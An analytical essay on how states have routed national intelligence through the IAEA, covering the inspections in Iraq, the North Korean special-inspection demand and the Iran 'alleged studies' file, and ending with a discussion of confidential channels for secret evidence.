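# How states pass intelligence through international organizations to make accusations credible, and whether an AI agency could play that part

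## How an international inspectorate comes to hold national intelligence

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna checks whether countries that have renounced nuclear weapons are keeping their word. Its inspectors measure nuclear material, take samples and read operating records. Since 1991 it has also received intelligence from its member states, first about Iraq, then about North Korea and later, on a larger scale, about Iran.

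A government may learn from an agent or a satellite that a rival is building a secret plant. If it announces this without proof, governments that distrust it will not believe it. If it publishes the proof, the rival can work out who talked or how much the satellite can see, and act accordingly. Scholars use the term "disclosure dilemma" for the position of a state that would gain by revealing a violation but would lose intelligence sources and methods by doing so. One way out is to give the proof in confidence to an international body, which can examine it, send inspectors, and report in its own name. Some hold that this is the only way to use such intelligence without exposing its sources, while others think it presents one side's case as a neutral finding.

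### The agency and its powers

Safeguards are the accounting, inspection and analysis by which the IAEA checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, every member state without nuclear weapons must conclude a safeguards agreement covering all the nuclear material on its territory. For two decades the work resembled an audit, in which a state declared its reactors and stocks and inspectors confirmed that the declared material was where the state had recorded it. Hibbs (2012) points out in *The Plan for IAEA Safeguards* that this accounting was not meant to find plants a state had left undeclared.

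The IAEA's Secretariat, the permanent staff under a Director General, inspects, analyses and writes the reports. The Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states, receives the reports and votes on whether a state is in breach. If it finds a breach, the Board calls on the state to remedy it and reports it to all IAEA members and to the Security Council and General Assembly of the United Nations. The agency's own powers end there. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), a study for the US Congress, notes that the IAEA cannot compel a state to let inspectors in. Only the Security Council can make the request binding and, in the last resort, back it with force.

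The agreements contain one stronger instrument, the special inspection. If the agency considers the information a state has provided inadequate, it may ask for access to more places, including ones the state never declared. The clauses, which appear in the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), require the agency to consult the state and seek its agreement first. If the state refuses, the Board may decide that access is essential and urgent and call on the state to grant it without delay. Before the 1990s, the agency had never tried to carry out a special inspection at an undeclared site.

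### Iraq, 1991

Iraq belonged to the treaty, and IAEA inspectors visited its declared reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, twice a year. They correctly found no significant diversion of the declared material. The weapons programme used other material and other buildings, some of them at Tuwaitha. David Fischer writes in his history of the IAEA, which the agency published in 1997, that a high earth bank hid much of the site and that only a low flight over it would have revealed how much was going on there.

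Early in 1991 an Iraqi scientist defected and reported that Iraq was developing electromagnetic separation, a method of enriching uranium that the United States had used in the Second World War and then abandoned for a cheaper one. Fischer calls the claim "seemingly incredible". By then a US-led coalition was driving Iraq out of Kuwait, and in April the Security Council ordered Iraq to open its nuclear activities to the IAEA. The Council also created a Special Commission for Iraq's other weapons. According to the United Nations record of a General Assembly debate that October, the Commission also told the IAEA which undeclared nuclear sites to inspect, choosing them from information that member states had supplied.

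The information was good. In June 1991 Iraqi officials kept inspectors out of sites on the list, but the inspectors saw lorries leaving with parts of separation machines. On 18 July the IAEA Board found Iraq in violation, the first such finding since safeguards began in 1959. Only Iraq, which had a seat on the Board, opposed it. By the end of October, after seven inspections, the IAEA had uncovered three separate enrichment programmes and conclusive evidence of work on an implosion bomb.

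Until then, Fischer writes, governments had been reluctant to give intelligence to any international organisation, for fear of disclosing a source or showing what their satellites could detect. The United States accepted that risk over Iraq, but in conditions that no ordinary safeguards case would reproduce. Iraq had just lost a war and had agreed to let inspectors move freely, so they could check a tip by driving to the place. Other governments did not have to take the Americans' word, because they could read what the inspectors had found. The IAEA treated this work as a special operation under the Security Council's authority rather than as safeguards, which left open what the agency might do in peacetime with intelligence about a state that had not been defeated.

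### Blix's two specialists

Hans Blix, the Director General, wanted the exception to become standard practice. In July 1991 he told the Board that the agency could uncover hidden programmes with a high degree of assurance if it had three things: information about suspect sites, including information from national technical means (a state's own satellites, sensors and signals collection); an unequivocal right to visit those sites at short notice; and the Security Council's backing when a state refused.

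Three months later, Blix (1991) put the case to the US Senate in *Statement by IAEA Director General Hans Blix on IAEA Inspections in Iraq*. The agency had some 200 inspectors for almost 1,000 installations and could not search the whole of a country. It also could not do intelligence work itself, but Blix saw no reason why a special unit should not receive selected information from members' satellites. He said the agency had not used special inspections at undeclared sites mainly because it had never had any information pointing to one.

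On 5 December 1991 Blix asked the Board for a unit of two specialists who would answer directly to the Director General, according to Maslov and Ustinov (2020), whose *IAEA Verification Activities* gives the fullest account of the debate. Both are Russian diplomats writing in a personal capacity, and both are uneasy about what came of the proposal. The specialists would receive information from third parties, analyse it, and advise whether to use it. The agency could also first ask the accused state for an explanation, which Blix thought would avoid infringing its sovereignty. He granted that states might have ulterior reasons for supplying information and that the agency should not rely on it unconditionally. But he thought ignoring it would be a bigger mistake, since official declarations were not always wholly true either, and an agency that had worked only from what Baghdad told it would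 have been a "paper tiger".

Western governments fully backed the plan, but the Group of 77, the developing countries' bloc, did not. Its members said that the IAEA would become another Interpol, dependent on what national intelligence services chose to give it, and that a Director General who invited such material was giving the services' activities legitimacy they should not have. They held that safeguards rested on respect for sovereignty and non-interference, and that one state's cheating was no reason to doubt the rest. Many added that the firms and countries that had sold Iraq its equipment were equally to blame. The Soviet delegation agreed that the agency needed new tools but warned of serious political and technical problems in using them.

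The point about exporters was fair, but it had no bearing on whether the agency should read intelligence. The objection about sovereignty was stronger than its wording suggests, and Blix had already conceded part of it in Washington. He told senators that safeguards were meant to treat states equally, as an airport security check treats passengers, and that prejudice against any country without reasonable cause would endanger acceptance of the whole regime. Satellite tips cannot treat states equally, because they come from the few states that own satellites and concern the states those few distrust.

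On 25 February 1992 the Board reached a compromise, reaffirming the agency's right "to obtain and to have access to additional information and locations", in accordance with the Statute and the safeguards agreements. It also confirmed that the agency should verify that a state's declaration was complete as well as correct, so the agency's job now clearly included looking for undeclared material. Accounts differ on what the Board decided about intelligence. Fischer writes that it agreed to proposals to give the agency more information, including the results of national intelligence operations. Maslov and Ustinov write that Blix's key proposal, a call on all members to hand over what they knew about other states' violations, "was not tackled".

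Both can be more or less right. The words "additional information" are broad enough to include a satellite photograph, and nothing in the compromise forbade the Secretariat to accept one. But the Board did not ask any state to provide intelligence, and it set no rules for receiving it, weighing it or telling other members about it. By May 1993, when Blix told the Board that the Secretariat had taken steps to collect and analyse the safeguards information that members sent in, the Secretariat had already used some of it.

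### North Korea, 1992 to 1993

North Korea had joined the treaty in 1985 but brought its safeguards agreement into force only in April 1992. In its initial report, on 4 May, it listed a "Radiochemical Laboratory", a nearly finished plant built to separate plutonium from used reactor fuel. It said it had run the process once, in 1990, on some damaged fuel rods, and it showed the inspectors less than 100 grams of plutonium. The inspectors took samples, and a participant recalls in PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, an oral history from a US national laboratory, that the North Koreans agreed readily to the sampling because they had no idea how much the agency could now learn from a smear.

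The IAEA learned that North Korea's declaration could not be right. The plutonium and the waste did not come from the same operation, and the agency's analyses suggested several reprocessing runs rather than one. Blix told the Security Council in April 1993 that the plutonium and waste were "like two gloves which don't match" (IAEA 1993). There had to be more waste that matched the plutonium, and more plutonium that matched the waste. The agency could not tell from its analyses whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

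The agency therefore looked for waste, which is far harder to hide. A few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but by Blix's figures each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. At this point the agency received third-party information, meaning information about a state that comes from neither that state nor the agency's own inspections. Blix told the Council only that it came from "a third party", but Fischer names the United States as the source.

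In September 1992 North Korea let two IAEA officials into a building near the laboratory, where they saw one storey with military equipment in it. Satellite pictures taken during its construction later showed a storey underneath, since hidden by landscaping, whose layout strongly suggested a waste store. Pictures from that autumn showed a second location being covered with earth, its road removed and trees and shrubs planted on top. Inspectors had seen a waste site with a very similar layout at Tuwaitha, so they did not depend wholly on the Americans to interpret the pictures. The agency also dropped another site that it had reason to think was waste-related, after the two officials visited it in September and came away convinced that it was not nuclear at all.

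Blix first asked to visit the two remaining sites informally and take samples, relying on an earlier North Korean invitation. When that failed, a senior team went to Pyongyang in January 1993. The North Koreans refused, saying that the sites were military and that the agency had used information from a third party. The team answered that the agency's doubts came from its own analysis of North Korea's material, and that given those doubts it could not ignore what it had been told about the sites. On 9 February the IAEA formally demanded a special inspection, the first it had ever demanded for an undeclared site.

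The Board took up the matter in closed session later that month because, Blix said, the Secretariat's experts would be presenting confidential safeguards material. The experts explained the mismatch between plutonium and waste, then showed the governors the pictures. The inspector in PNNL's oral history, who took over the North Korean file soon afterwards, remembers this as the first such presentation to the Board. Earlier meetings had consisted of statements and discussion, but now the governors had to sit quietly while the staff took them through images of a waste area before and after its burial. The inspector says "that was enough" for the Board to approve the request. On 25 February it adopted a resolution without a vote, calling on North Korea to give access and asking Blix to report back within a month.

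The United States gave up some secrecy in the session, because companies did not yet sell satellite pictures of this kind and every governor in the room could now judge what American satellites could photograph. A government can reveal less by blurring an image before handing it over, but Hibbs (2012), in *Intel Inside*, observes that degraded evidence is also harder to authenticate. Fischer judged the pictures of North Korea good enough to convince the Board, and he considers the episode a useful precedent for the agency's access to national intelligence.

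It did not get inspectors into the two sites. On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty, and four days later it accused IAEA officials of joining a hostile state's plot against it. On 1 April the Board found North Korea in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council, which in May only invited North Korea to meet its obligations. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June. Under its October 1994 deal with the United States, inspectors would have to wait at least another five years or so to see the suspected waste stores.

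### Laundering, and three acts that go by the name

Critics call this "laundering", a term from political science that was originally milder than an insult. Abbott and Snidal (1998), in *Why States Act Through Formal International Organizations*, asked what such bodies do for states that looser arrangements cannot. Much of their answer concerned independence, an organisation's capacity to act with some freedom from its members. Independence makes laundering possible because a step that a government would reject if it came directly from another government becomes acceptable when it comes through a body that is, or seems, independent of both. Abbott and Snidal knew the word's association with dirty money and did not mean that the organisation must be doing wrong. The Office of Technology Assessment gives what amounts to a harmless example, in which IAEA inspectors took samples at North Korean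 plants that the United States would almost certainly never have been able to visit.

Laundering intelligence means passing a national accusation through an international body so that it appears neutral. Whether that appearance is deserved depends on what the body did with the accusation before passing it on, and on which of three different acts is meant. People on both sides of the argument tend to conflate the three.

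A state may tip off inspectors about where to look. They then inspect the site and report their own findings, so nobody has to rely on the tip, even if it came from a tainted source or served a selfish motive. Iraq in 1991 was close to a pure case of this. A tip can still distort the choice of target, which the Group of 77 had some reason to fear.

Supplying evidence requires more trust than supplying a tip, because the state's own material becomes part of the agency's case. The governments that judge the case have to trust that the material is genuine and that nothing has been cut from it. The pictures of North Korea began as a tip and became evidence in the Board's closed session because the inspectors could not get in to gather their own.

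The third act is to have the body state the conclusion, so that the accusation comes from the agency instead of the accuser. The Board did this with North Korea in April 1993, but its conclusion was narrow. It found that North Korea was in breach of its agreement and that the agency could not verify that no material had gone to weapons, but it did not find that the buried structures held nuclear waste. A government that thought the satellite pictures worthless could still have voted for both findings because of the laboratory results and the refusal of access. On Iran, the agency would have to say much more on the basis of documents from other states.

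## How member states' documents became the IAEA's case on Iran, 2005 to 2015

By 2005, when American officials first showed the IAEA documents about an Iranian warhead, the agency already had its own case against Iran. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2011), the report those documents eventually led to, describes how that case began. In 2002 open sources revealed that Iran was building a large underground plant at Natanz and a heavy water plant at Arak. Over the next two years inspectors confirmed that Iran had used undeclared nuclear material in experiments going back to the late 1970s, some of which involved enriching uranium and separating plutonium. Iran admitted that it had dealt with a clandestine supply network and that organisations linked to its Ministry of Defence had taken part in some of the undeclared work. This earlier case concerned nuclear material,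 which the agency knows how to measure, but the American documents were mostly about missiles and explosives, which it had far fewer means of checking.

### The laptop

The documents reached the United States in 2004. The Washington Times (2005) reported that an Iranian source had supplied them on a laptop and that "not all the papers are considered authentic". In July 2005, senior US intelligence officials met the IAEA's leaders in Vienna and showed them material from more than a thousand pages of simulations and accounts of experiments, according to a New York Times story relayed by the NZ Herald. American officials also showed documents from the laptop to several other governments.

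The IAEA came to call this collection the "alleged studies documentation". Part of it dealt with the green salt project, a process for making uranium tetrafluoride, which is a step toward either enriched uranium or uranium metal. Other papers described tests of high explosives. The largest body of work concerned the re-entry vehicle of Iran's Shahab-3 missile, the nose section that carries the payload back through the atmosphere, and how to fit a new payload inside it.

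Diplomats in Vienna did not find the laptop especially convincing. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Calls U.S. Data on Iran's Nuclear Aims Unreliable*, they gave more weight to a 15-page document on shaping enriched uranium for a bomb core, which inspectors had themselves come across while looking through papers in Tehran in November 2005.

The agency asked Iran for a meeting about the studies and in February 2006 described them in a formal report. Arms Control Wonk's *IAEA GOV/2006/15* (2006), a post on a specialist blog, quotes the passage. The Secretariat wrote that information "had been made available" to it, without saying by whom, and that the green salt, explosives and missile work appeared to have "administrative interconnections". Matthew Bunn, a nuclear expert at Harvard, told the New York Times that the agency had not said this before and that it was interesting to see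 it give the idea credence. Arms Control Wonk (2006) agreed. The connection mattered because a uranium process can be civilian and explosives research can be conventional, but it is hard to think of an innocent reason for managing both together with a missile warhead.

### Eighty-six pages on a screen

In August 2007 Iran and the agency agreed on a work plan to settle their open questions. By February 2008 the agency had closed six of them, and the alleged studies were the main issue left. On 14 February the United States made the laptop evidence available to the agency, as Arms Control Wonk's *Briefings on Iran's Weaponization Work* (2008) recounts. Later that month Olli Heinonen, the head of the IAEA's Safeguards Department, briefed the member states. According to notes described in the Los Angeles Times' *Iran papers imply atomic subterfuge*, Heinonen told them that the agency had collected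 corroborating evidence from the intelligence services of several countries. The payload in the drawings was designed to explode about 600 yards above its target, which Heinonen suggested made sense only for a nuclear warhead.

Between February and May the agency took Iranian officials through the material. Ali Asghar Soltanieh, Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, described the procedure to the Board in June, in remarks carried by Iran Watch's *U.S. Ignores Outcome of IAEA Technical Examination of its Allegations* (2008). He said the agency had shown the Iranians 86 pages as slides and they had spent three days taking notes, but they received no copies because the United States had not given permission. ElBaradei also told the Board that the agency had received much of the information only in electronic form and was "unfortunately not authorized" to pass on copies (*Introductory Statement by Director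 General Mohamed ElBaradei*). According to Soltanieh, Heinonen had told the Iranians that they were seeing everything. The agency later put the collection at over a thousand pages, which is hard to reconcile with the 86 pages shown unless the slides were a selection.

Iran replied on 14 May with a 117-page assessment. It accepted that some of the names of people, places and organisations were correct, but called the documents forged and the data fabricated. Its objections were largely about form. Soltanieh told the Board that none of the pages bore a classification mark, that the few laid out as letters did not follow the Ministry of Defence's format, and that only some Persian words tied any of the material to Iran. A senior agency official later confirmed anonymously that he was right about the markings, according to Common Dreams' *IAEA Conceals Evidence Iran Documents Were Forged* (2009).

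Iran had also handed over its own copy of one of the papers, a May 2003 letter from an Iranian engineering firm, thereby confirming that the letter itself existed. Iran's copy lacked the handwritten notes about a missile re-entry vehicle that appeared on the American version, and Common Dreams (2008) treated this difference as central to the argument over authenticity. The public record does not show whether a forger added the notes or someone jotted them on a different copy.

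The missing markings are weak evidence of forgery, because a competent forger would have had reasons to include them and a real covert project may have had reasons to leave them off. Iran had a better complaint, which the IAEA (2008) recorded that September, that it could not prove the documents were fabricated without copies of them. Still, Iran already had most of the information it needed to answer the substance of the allegations. It could have explained what the engineers whose names it recognised had been doing in 2002 and 2003, but it wrote mostly about the documents' form and format.

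Iran did make one large concession when it agreed, at a meeting in Tehran in May 2008, that the information, if true, would amount to a nuclear weapons programme. The agency had worked out what kind of payload the drawings could represent, with help from experts from states that had not supplied the information. They compared nuclear, chemical, biological and conventional warheads, among other possibilities, on features such as the size of the chamber, the height of the burst, the multiple detonators and the lack of any way to release the contents. They ruled out every payload other than a nuclear one that might be meant to burst in the air. Iran's concession left authenticity as the main point in dispute, and the payload study could not help settle it, because anyone forging plans for a nuclear warhead would include the same features.

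Soltanieh asked the Board whether a state that gives the agency documents also has the right to dictate how and when the Secretariat uses them. The question was fair, because the United States had avoided publishing the file by going through the IAEA but had kept control over who could examine it. As a result, the agency was pressing Iran to respond to documents that it could not give to Iran.

### From "consistent" to "credible"

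The agency expressed more confidence in the documents over the next three years. The journalist Gareth Porter, a critic of the agency's handling of the file, has compared its wording. In May 2008 the Secretariat wrote that the information "appears to be generally consistent". In February 2010, after ElBaradei had left, it wrote that the material was "broadly consistent and credible" in its technical detail, its dates, and the people and organisations it named.

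Between those two reports the agency had quarrelled in public over how much to say. In September 2009 the IAEA's *Recent Media Report on Iran* repeated that the agency had "no concrete proof" of a past or present Iranian weapons programme. Some member states were accusing ElBaradei of holding back what the staff knew. He called the charge politically motivated and baseless in *Introductory Statement by IAEA Director General Mohamed ElBaradei*, and complained of attempts to undermine the Secretariat's independence. Within weeks the Institute for Science and International Security (2009), a Washington research group, published excerpts from an internal agency assessment in which the staff had written that Iran formally declared the start of a warhead development programme in early 2002.

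The public statement and the internal draft are less contradictory than they look, because information can be credible without being proof. ElBaradei and the staff may have disagreed mainly about whether the agency should publish a judgement that fell short of proof. Yukiya Amano, ElBaradei's successor, decided that it should. By then the agency also had more information, because member states had kept sending material and its own staff had found some.

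### The annex of November 2011

On 8 November 2011 Amano sent the Board the report GOV/2011/65. Its body mostly covers routine safeguards matters, such as centrifuge counts and uranium weights. The annex covers the "possible military dimensions" of Iran's programme, the agency's term for questions about weapons-related work. According to the Secretariat's outline of the programme there, a Physics Research Centre in Tehran managed the early efforts. Around the turn of the century its work passed to the AMAD Plan, a structured programme of nuclear weapons work under Mohsen Fakhrizadeh. Senior officials stopped the plan abruptly in late 2003, and some of the activities later resumed under other organisations that Fakhrizadeh headed. The annex's twelve technical sections cover activities from buying equipment to preparing for a nuclear test.

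Before these sections, the Secretariat explained in five paragraphs why it considered the information credible. It began with the alleged studies documentation, the source of most of the detail about the AMAD Plan. The collection ran to over a thousand pages of correspondence, reports, slides, videos and engineering drawings. The materials were technically complex and interconnected, and they showed work developing over time. Some of the correspondence was the routine kind that people in a real programme exchange. Iran objected that electronic files were easy to fabricate, but the Secretariat wrote that the collection was too comprehensive and complex for forgery to be likely.

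Six groups of engineers had supposedly worked on the re-entry vehicle, and the agency found their many technical reports consistent with one another. Consistency is difficult to fake across so much material, so this is a good argument against the idea that somebody invented the whole file. It is a much weaker argument that any single page is authentic, because someone altering a genuine collection would need to change only a few sheets, and the authentic material around them would make the changes harder to notice. The Washington Times had reported roughly similar doubts in 2005, when it wrote that some of the papers might not be authentic.

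The Secretariat also wrote that it had met the supplying state several times to question it about "the forensics it had carried out" and to learn more about the underlying sources. So the accusing state had itself done the forensic work that the Secretariat mentions. The agency could ask how the state had done the tests, but much of the material was electronic, so the agency had no paper or ink to test for itself.

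The Secretariat then added further information from more than ten member states, including procurement and financial records, details of individuals' travel, health and safety paperwork, and documents on manufacturing explosive components. It wrote that this information "reinforces and tends to corroborate" the alleged studies. The agency had also searched the scientific literature, bought satellite images, carried out its own inspections and interviewed people involved. One of them, a member of the supply network, said in 2007 that Iran had received design information for a nuclear explosive.

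The last consideration was Iran's behaviour. Its answers had been slow, vague and sometimes contradictory, and in late 2003 and early 2004 it had cleared the whole site where the Physics Research Centre once stood. This is a reason to doubt Iran's denials, though not by itself a reason to think a given document is genuine.

The Secretariat concluded from all this that the information was "overall, credible" and came from "a wide variety of independent sources". By saying "overall", it could vouch for the collection without vouching for every document in it. It did not rank the twelve sections by the strength of their evidence or list any items it had set aside.

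### Ten contributors and how many sources?

The Secretariat did not name the states that supplied intelligence, but it usually indicated how many states had made a claim, and often there was only one. A single state reported that Iran had access to a design for multipoint initiation, which sets off explosive at many points at once to crush a nuclear core evenly. The same state described a 2003 experiment with the system and gave its location. The claims about work after 2003 had especially little support. Slavin (2011) pointed out on the day of the report that only one state had reported later work on a neutron initiator, the component that starts the chain reaction, and two had reported computer modelling of a bomb in 2008 and 2009.

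In other passages the agency disclosed less about where its information came from. In May 2008 it had been unable to demonstrate to Iran any connection between the green salt project and the missile work. By 2011 it could, because it had since been "shown documents which established a connection". This was the link between uranium and the warhead, but a reader cannot tell who showed the agency the documents or whether it kept copies. The Secretariat wrote that instances of equipment purchases had "either been uncovered by the Agency itself or been made known to it", without saying which were its own discoveries and which were other people's tips. It also wrote that it had directly examined part of some information about simulated bomb components, so it presumably knew the rest only from a description. "Information" here can mean a document, a briefing or a summary that an intelligence service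 wrote for the occasion.

In one place, readers can piece together where the evidence came from. A member state reported that Iran had tested whether its firing equipment would work over a long distance, down a deep shaft. There was also a document in Persian on safety arrangements for a nuclear test. The Secretariat attributes both to the state that provided the alleged studies, so they do not come from separate sources.

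Newspapers had identified that state as the United States in 2005, and Soltanieh told the Board in 2008 that all but one of the documents shown to Iran had come from the Americans. Calling it "a Member State" may have helped to protect whoever had obtained the laptop, but it could hardly conceal the government's identity. The other contributors did remain anonymous, so readers could not tell which governments had joined the case, or whether any of them had no existing dispute with Iran.

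Ten contributing states may not be ten independent sources, because intelligence services exchange material and two governments may be passing on the same report. Corroboration requires evidence that does not depend on the source of the original claim. Global Issues' *Report Ties Dubious Iran Nuclear Docs to Israel* (2009) gives an example that people interpret in opposite ways. An Israeli official said that the blueprints matched documents from his own agency's source, while a critic inferred that Israel had assembled the file.

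American officials had shown the laptop documents to other governments by 2005, and Heinonen briefed the whole membership in 2008. A report that matched the documents would be strong support if it reached the agency before those disclosures, but weaker if it arrived afterwards, because whoever wrote it could have honestly interpreted their own fragmentary evidence in light of what they had already seen. The Secretariat seldom said when it received an item, so readers of the annex cannot tell which reports came before the disclosures.

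The same uncertainty applies to what may be the most impressive match in the annex, between the dimensions of the explosive system in the 2003 experiment and those of the payload in the missile drawings. If two intelligence services had found those figures separately, it would be very hard to explain the match by forgery. The Secretariat did not say whether the same state reported the experiment and supplied the drawings.

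But some of the corroboration was clearly independent. The agency established that a foreign explosives expert had been in Iran from about 1996 to 2002, and it did so by three separate routes, including the expert himself. A member state said he had spent much of his career in his own country's nuclear weapons programme. One of his publications helped the agency confirm the dimensions of a large steel vessel that member states said Iran had installed at the Parchin military complex to contain explosive tests. Iran had acknowledged developing fast-acting detonators, and two Iranian researchers had presented a paper on them.

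IRNA's *Amano's New Report Repetition of Unfounded Claims* (2011), the official Iranian response, went too far in dismissing all the evidence as material from the same old laptop. There was good independent support for the general claim that military organisations had worked on relevant technology before 2004, but for the warhead drawings the IAEA still depended heavily on one state's file.

### The final assessment

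Ten rounds of talks between January 2012 and May 2013 produced no agreement on how to resolve the questions, and progress came only when the wider diplomacy advanced. On 14 July 2015, the day Iran and six world powers concluded their nuclear deal, the agency and Iran signed a "Road-map". Under it, Iran would provide written explanations by 15 August, the two sides would finish their meetings and visits by 15 October, and Amano would deliver a final assessment by 15 December.

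The IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2 December 2015) covers the same twelve areas as the 2011 annex. Its findings on five of the allegations follow.

| Allegation | Source stated in 2011 | Finding in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Green salt: a process for making uranium salts outside the declared programme | Alleged studies documentation; further documents, supplier not stated, for the link to the warhead | Process design technically flawed and of low quality; no sign of an undeclared fuel cycle beyond what Iran had later declared |
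| Missile re-entry vehicle: fitting a spherical payload into the Shahab-3 | Alleged studies documentation; matching dimensions in information from member states | Two workshops described in the documents exist and fit the description; no other new information |
| Detonators: fast-acting types that can fire almost simultaneously | Alleged studies documentation; Iran's own statements; papers by Iranian researchers | Characteristics relevant to a nuclear device; growing civilian and conventional military use |
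| Parchin vessel: a chamber for large explosive tests | Member states; commercial satellite images; a foreign expert's publication | Images support a large cylinder at the site in 2000; not in the building in 2015; evidence does not support Iran's account of the building |
| Neutron work: a source to start the chain reaction | One member state on making capsules, another on testing them; one on work after 2004 | One indicator weaker than previously thought; no conclusion |

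In 2015 the agency upheld its central claim, assessing that Iran had carried out "a range of activities relevant to the development of a nuclear explosive device" before the end of 2003 as a coordinated effort. The Secretariat had written in 2011 that "the information indicates" such activities, but it now wrote that "the Agency assesses" them, which made the accusation the agency's own conclusion and no longer just a description of what it had been told. Iran continued to deny that the AMAD Plan had existed as a weapons effort, though during the Road-map talks it confirmed a significant part of what the agency had learned about the organisations involved.

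The agency also concluded that Iran had modelled a nuclear explosive device on computers, both before 2004 and between 2005 and 2009, although the calculations were incomplete and fragmentary. This was among the allegations that had looked thinly sourced in 2011, but member states had since sent more information consistent with it. The agency had noticed that some published papers by Iranian scientists shared wording, dimensions and other parameters with the studies that member states had described. The resemblance suggests that the studies came from real Iranian work, but a forger could have copied these details from the papers.

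The Secretariat narrowed other parts of the case in 2015. In 2011 it had written that some of the activities might still be going on, but in 2015 it found no credible indications of any after 2009. It also concluded that work after 2003 had not been part of a coordinated effort, and that the programme as a whole had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and the acquisition of certain skills. Albright, Heinonen and Stricker later compared this last judgement, in *Breaking Up and Reorienting Iran's Nuclear Weapons Program*, with plans for five warheads in documents that Israel seized in 2018.

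Two suspicions, one about uranium and one about bomb designs, also weakened. Member states had said that the AMAD Plan had kilograms of uranium metal available, and in 2011 inspectors found an apparent shortfall of nearly 20 kilograms of material at an Iranian laboratory. The agency re-evaluated the figures in 2014 and found that the amount was within normal measurement uncertainty. It also found no sign of Iranian work that it could trace directly to the supply network's bomb design information.

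Iran and the agency each had a point about detonators. Iran said it had wanted a safer type after several accidents, and gave the agency a list of five. The agency found that the dates did not fit and that the accidents had nothing to do with the detonator programme. Iran's second list, of six accidents, fitted better, though at least one did not seem to involve a detonator. The agency also became more willing to accept that the detonators could have innocent uses. In 2011 it described the non-nuclear applications as few, but by 2015 it acknowledged that they were growing.

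Parchin is the clearest case of evidence that came too late. Inspectors had visited the complex twice in 2005, following a member state's tip about explosive tests, but the areas they chose from satellite images did not include the right building. When the agency asked to see that building in February 2012, Iran refused, and satellite images then showed workers covering it, replacing parts of the walls and roof, demolishing five neighbouring structures and scraping the ground. Amano went inside on 20 September 2015 and found no explosives chamber, only signs of recent refurbishment. Iran said the building had always stored chemicals for making explosives, but the samples contained none of the compounds that long-term storage should have left. They did contain two particles of processed uranium, too few to indicate anything. The agency could therefore reject Iran's explanation but could not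 establish its own, and it wrote that Iran's activities at the site had "seriously undermined" verification.

The agency made the least progress on the warhead drawings, which were in some ways central to the original file. Iran let inspectors into two of the workshops where engineers had allegedly made prototype parts. Both matched the documents in location and capabilities, so whoever wrote the documents knew real places in Iranian industry. Since 2011 the agency had received no other information on the re-entry vehicle, and none at all on the warhead's firing system or on preparations for a test. It reached no separate conclusion about any of these three subjects. It did not revisit whether the documents were forged, except to repeat that it had found the information "overall, credible" in 2011. Its overall assessment does not mention neutron initiators.

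On 15 December 2015 the Board closed the matter unanimously. Its resolution, the IAEA's *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action implementation and verification and monitoring* (2015), "notes" Amano's assessment without endorsing or disputing it. The Board also noted that the agency and Iran had carried out all the activities in the Road-map on schedule, and that this "closes the Board's consideration of this item". Formally, then, the Board closed the file because the timetable had been completed, regardless of the quality of Iran's answers. The Board's twelve earlier resolutions on Iran would lapse once the agency had verified Iran's first steps under the nuclear deal.

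The Board had not given its view of the findings, so each side could describe them as it liked. Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, said the resolution showed that the country's nuclear programme was peaceful, according to The Iran Primer's *UN Closes File on Iran's Past Nuclear Work*. US Secretary of State John Kerry said Amano's report was consistent with the long-standing US assessment, VOA reported.

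## The case for a confidential channel

In 1978 the United States had clear indications that Pakistan had misled it about a secret nuclear weapons programme. American officials recognised in internal debates that publicity would help other governments to stop the programme and punish Pakistan, but they kept the information to themselves. *Secrets in Global Governance* (Carnegie and Carson 2020) argues that governments commonly withhold evidence when they catch another state cheating, and that an international body able to keep secrets can get them to share it. The book is the most systematic defence of the kind of arrangement that the United States and the IAEA used over Iran.

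### Why governments keep quiet

Carnegie and Carson call the gain from exposing a violator the "incrimination benefit". It may consist of penalties, diplomatic pressure, or a warning to other potential cheats. The opposing "adaptation cost" is the harm a government suffers when others change their behaviour because of what it has revealed. If a target's intercepted telephone calls appear in a newspaper, the target will find another way to communicate, and an agent whose report is published may go to prison or die.

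A government faces the disclosure dilemma only when it has a reason to publish its evidence and publishing would harm its interests. If the evidence incriminates a friendly state, the government has no reason to publish it. If the source has already been exposed, or the target cannot afford to move a plant underground, publishing would do little harm.

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the Kennedy administration published aerial photographs of Soviet missiles on the island, which rallied opinion against Moscow. But the following March, the CIA complained in a memorandum, which Carnegie and Carson quote, that the United States had revealed so much about its workings that "the Soviets will know exactly what mistakes to avoid in the future".

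A government might try to avoid the harm of disclosing its evidence by publishing only its conclusion. Carnegie and Carson think this usually fails, both because others distrust an accuser with a stake in the outcome and because they need the details to check a claim or act on it. For example, a peacekeeping mission that hears only that somebody has broken a ceasefire has nothing to investigate.

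Cuba is a partial exception. The Americans showed the photographs at the United Nations. According to War on the Rocks, a national security website, the world learned only later that Washington and London had also relied on Oleg Penkovsky, an officer in Soviet military intelligence. They could protect Penkovsky and still win the argument because they had other evidence they could safely show. A government whose only evidence came from a source like Penkovsky could not have made its case publicly without putting him at risk.

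A state could show the raw intelligence to trusted friends instead. In a nuclear case those might be Britain and Australia, but the state may need the votes of Ghana and Estonia on the IAEA's Board. Governments are also unlikely to let an international body do its own spying, because they would have to pay for it and would lose an advantage they think keeps them safe, and the body might one day spy on them.

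### The bank vault

The remaining option is to give the evidence to a body that can keep it secret and whose judgement other governments will believe. Carnegie and Carson argue that an international organisation handling sensitive information needs a confidentiality system, meaning the rules, storage and staff controls that limit who sees a document. It also needs a reputation for technical and unbiased assessment. Earlier scholars had mostly valued international organisations for sharing information with all their members. Carnegie and Carson estimate that almost half of these organisations already have some process for handling sensitive information.

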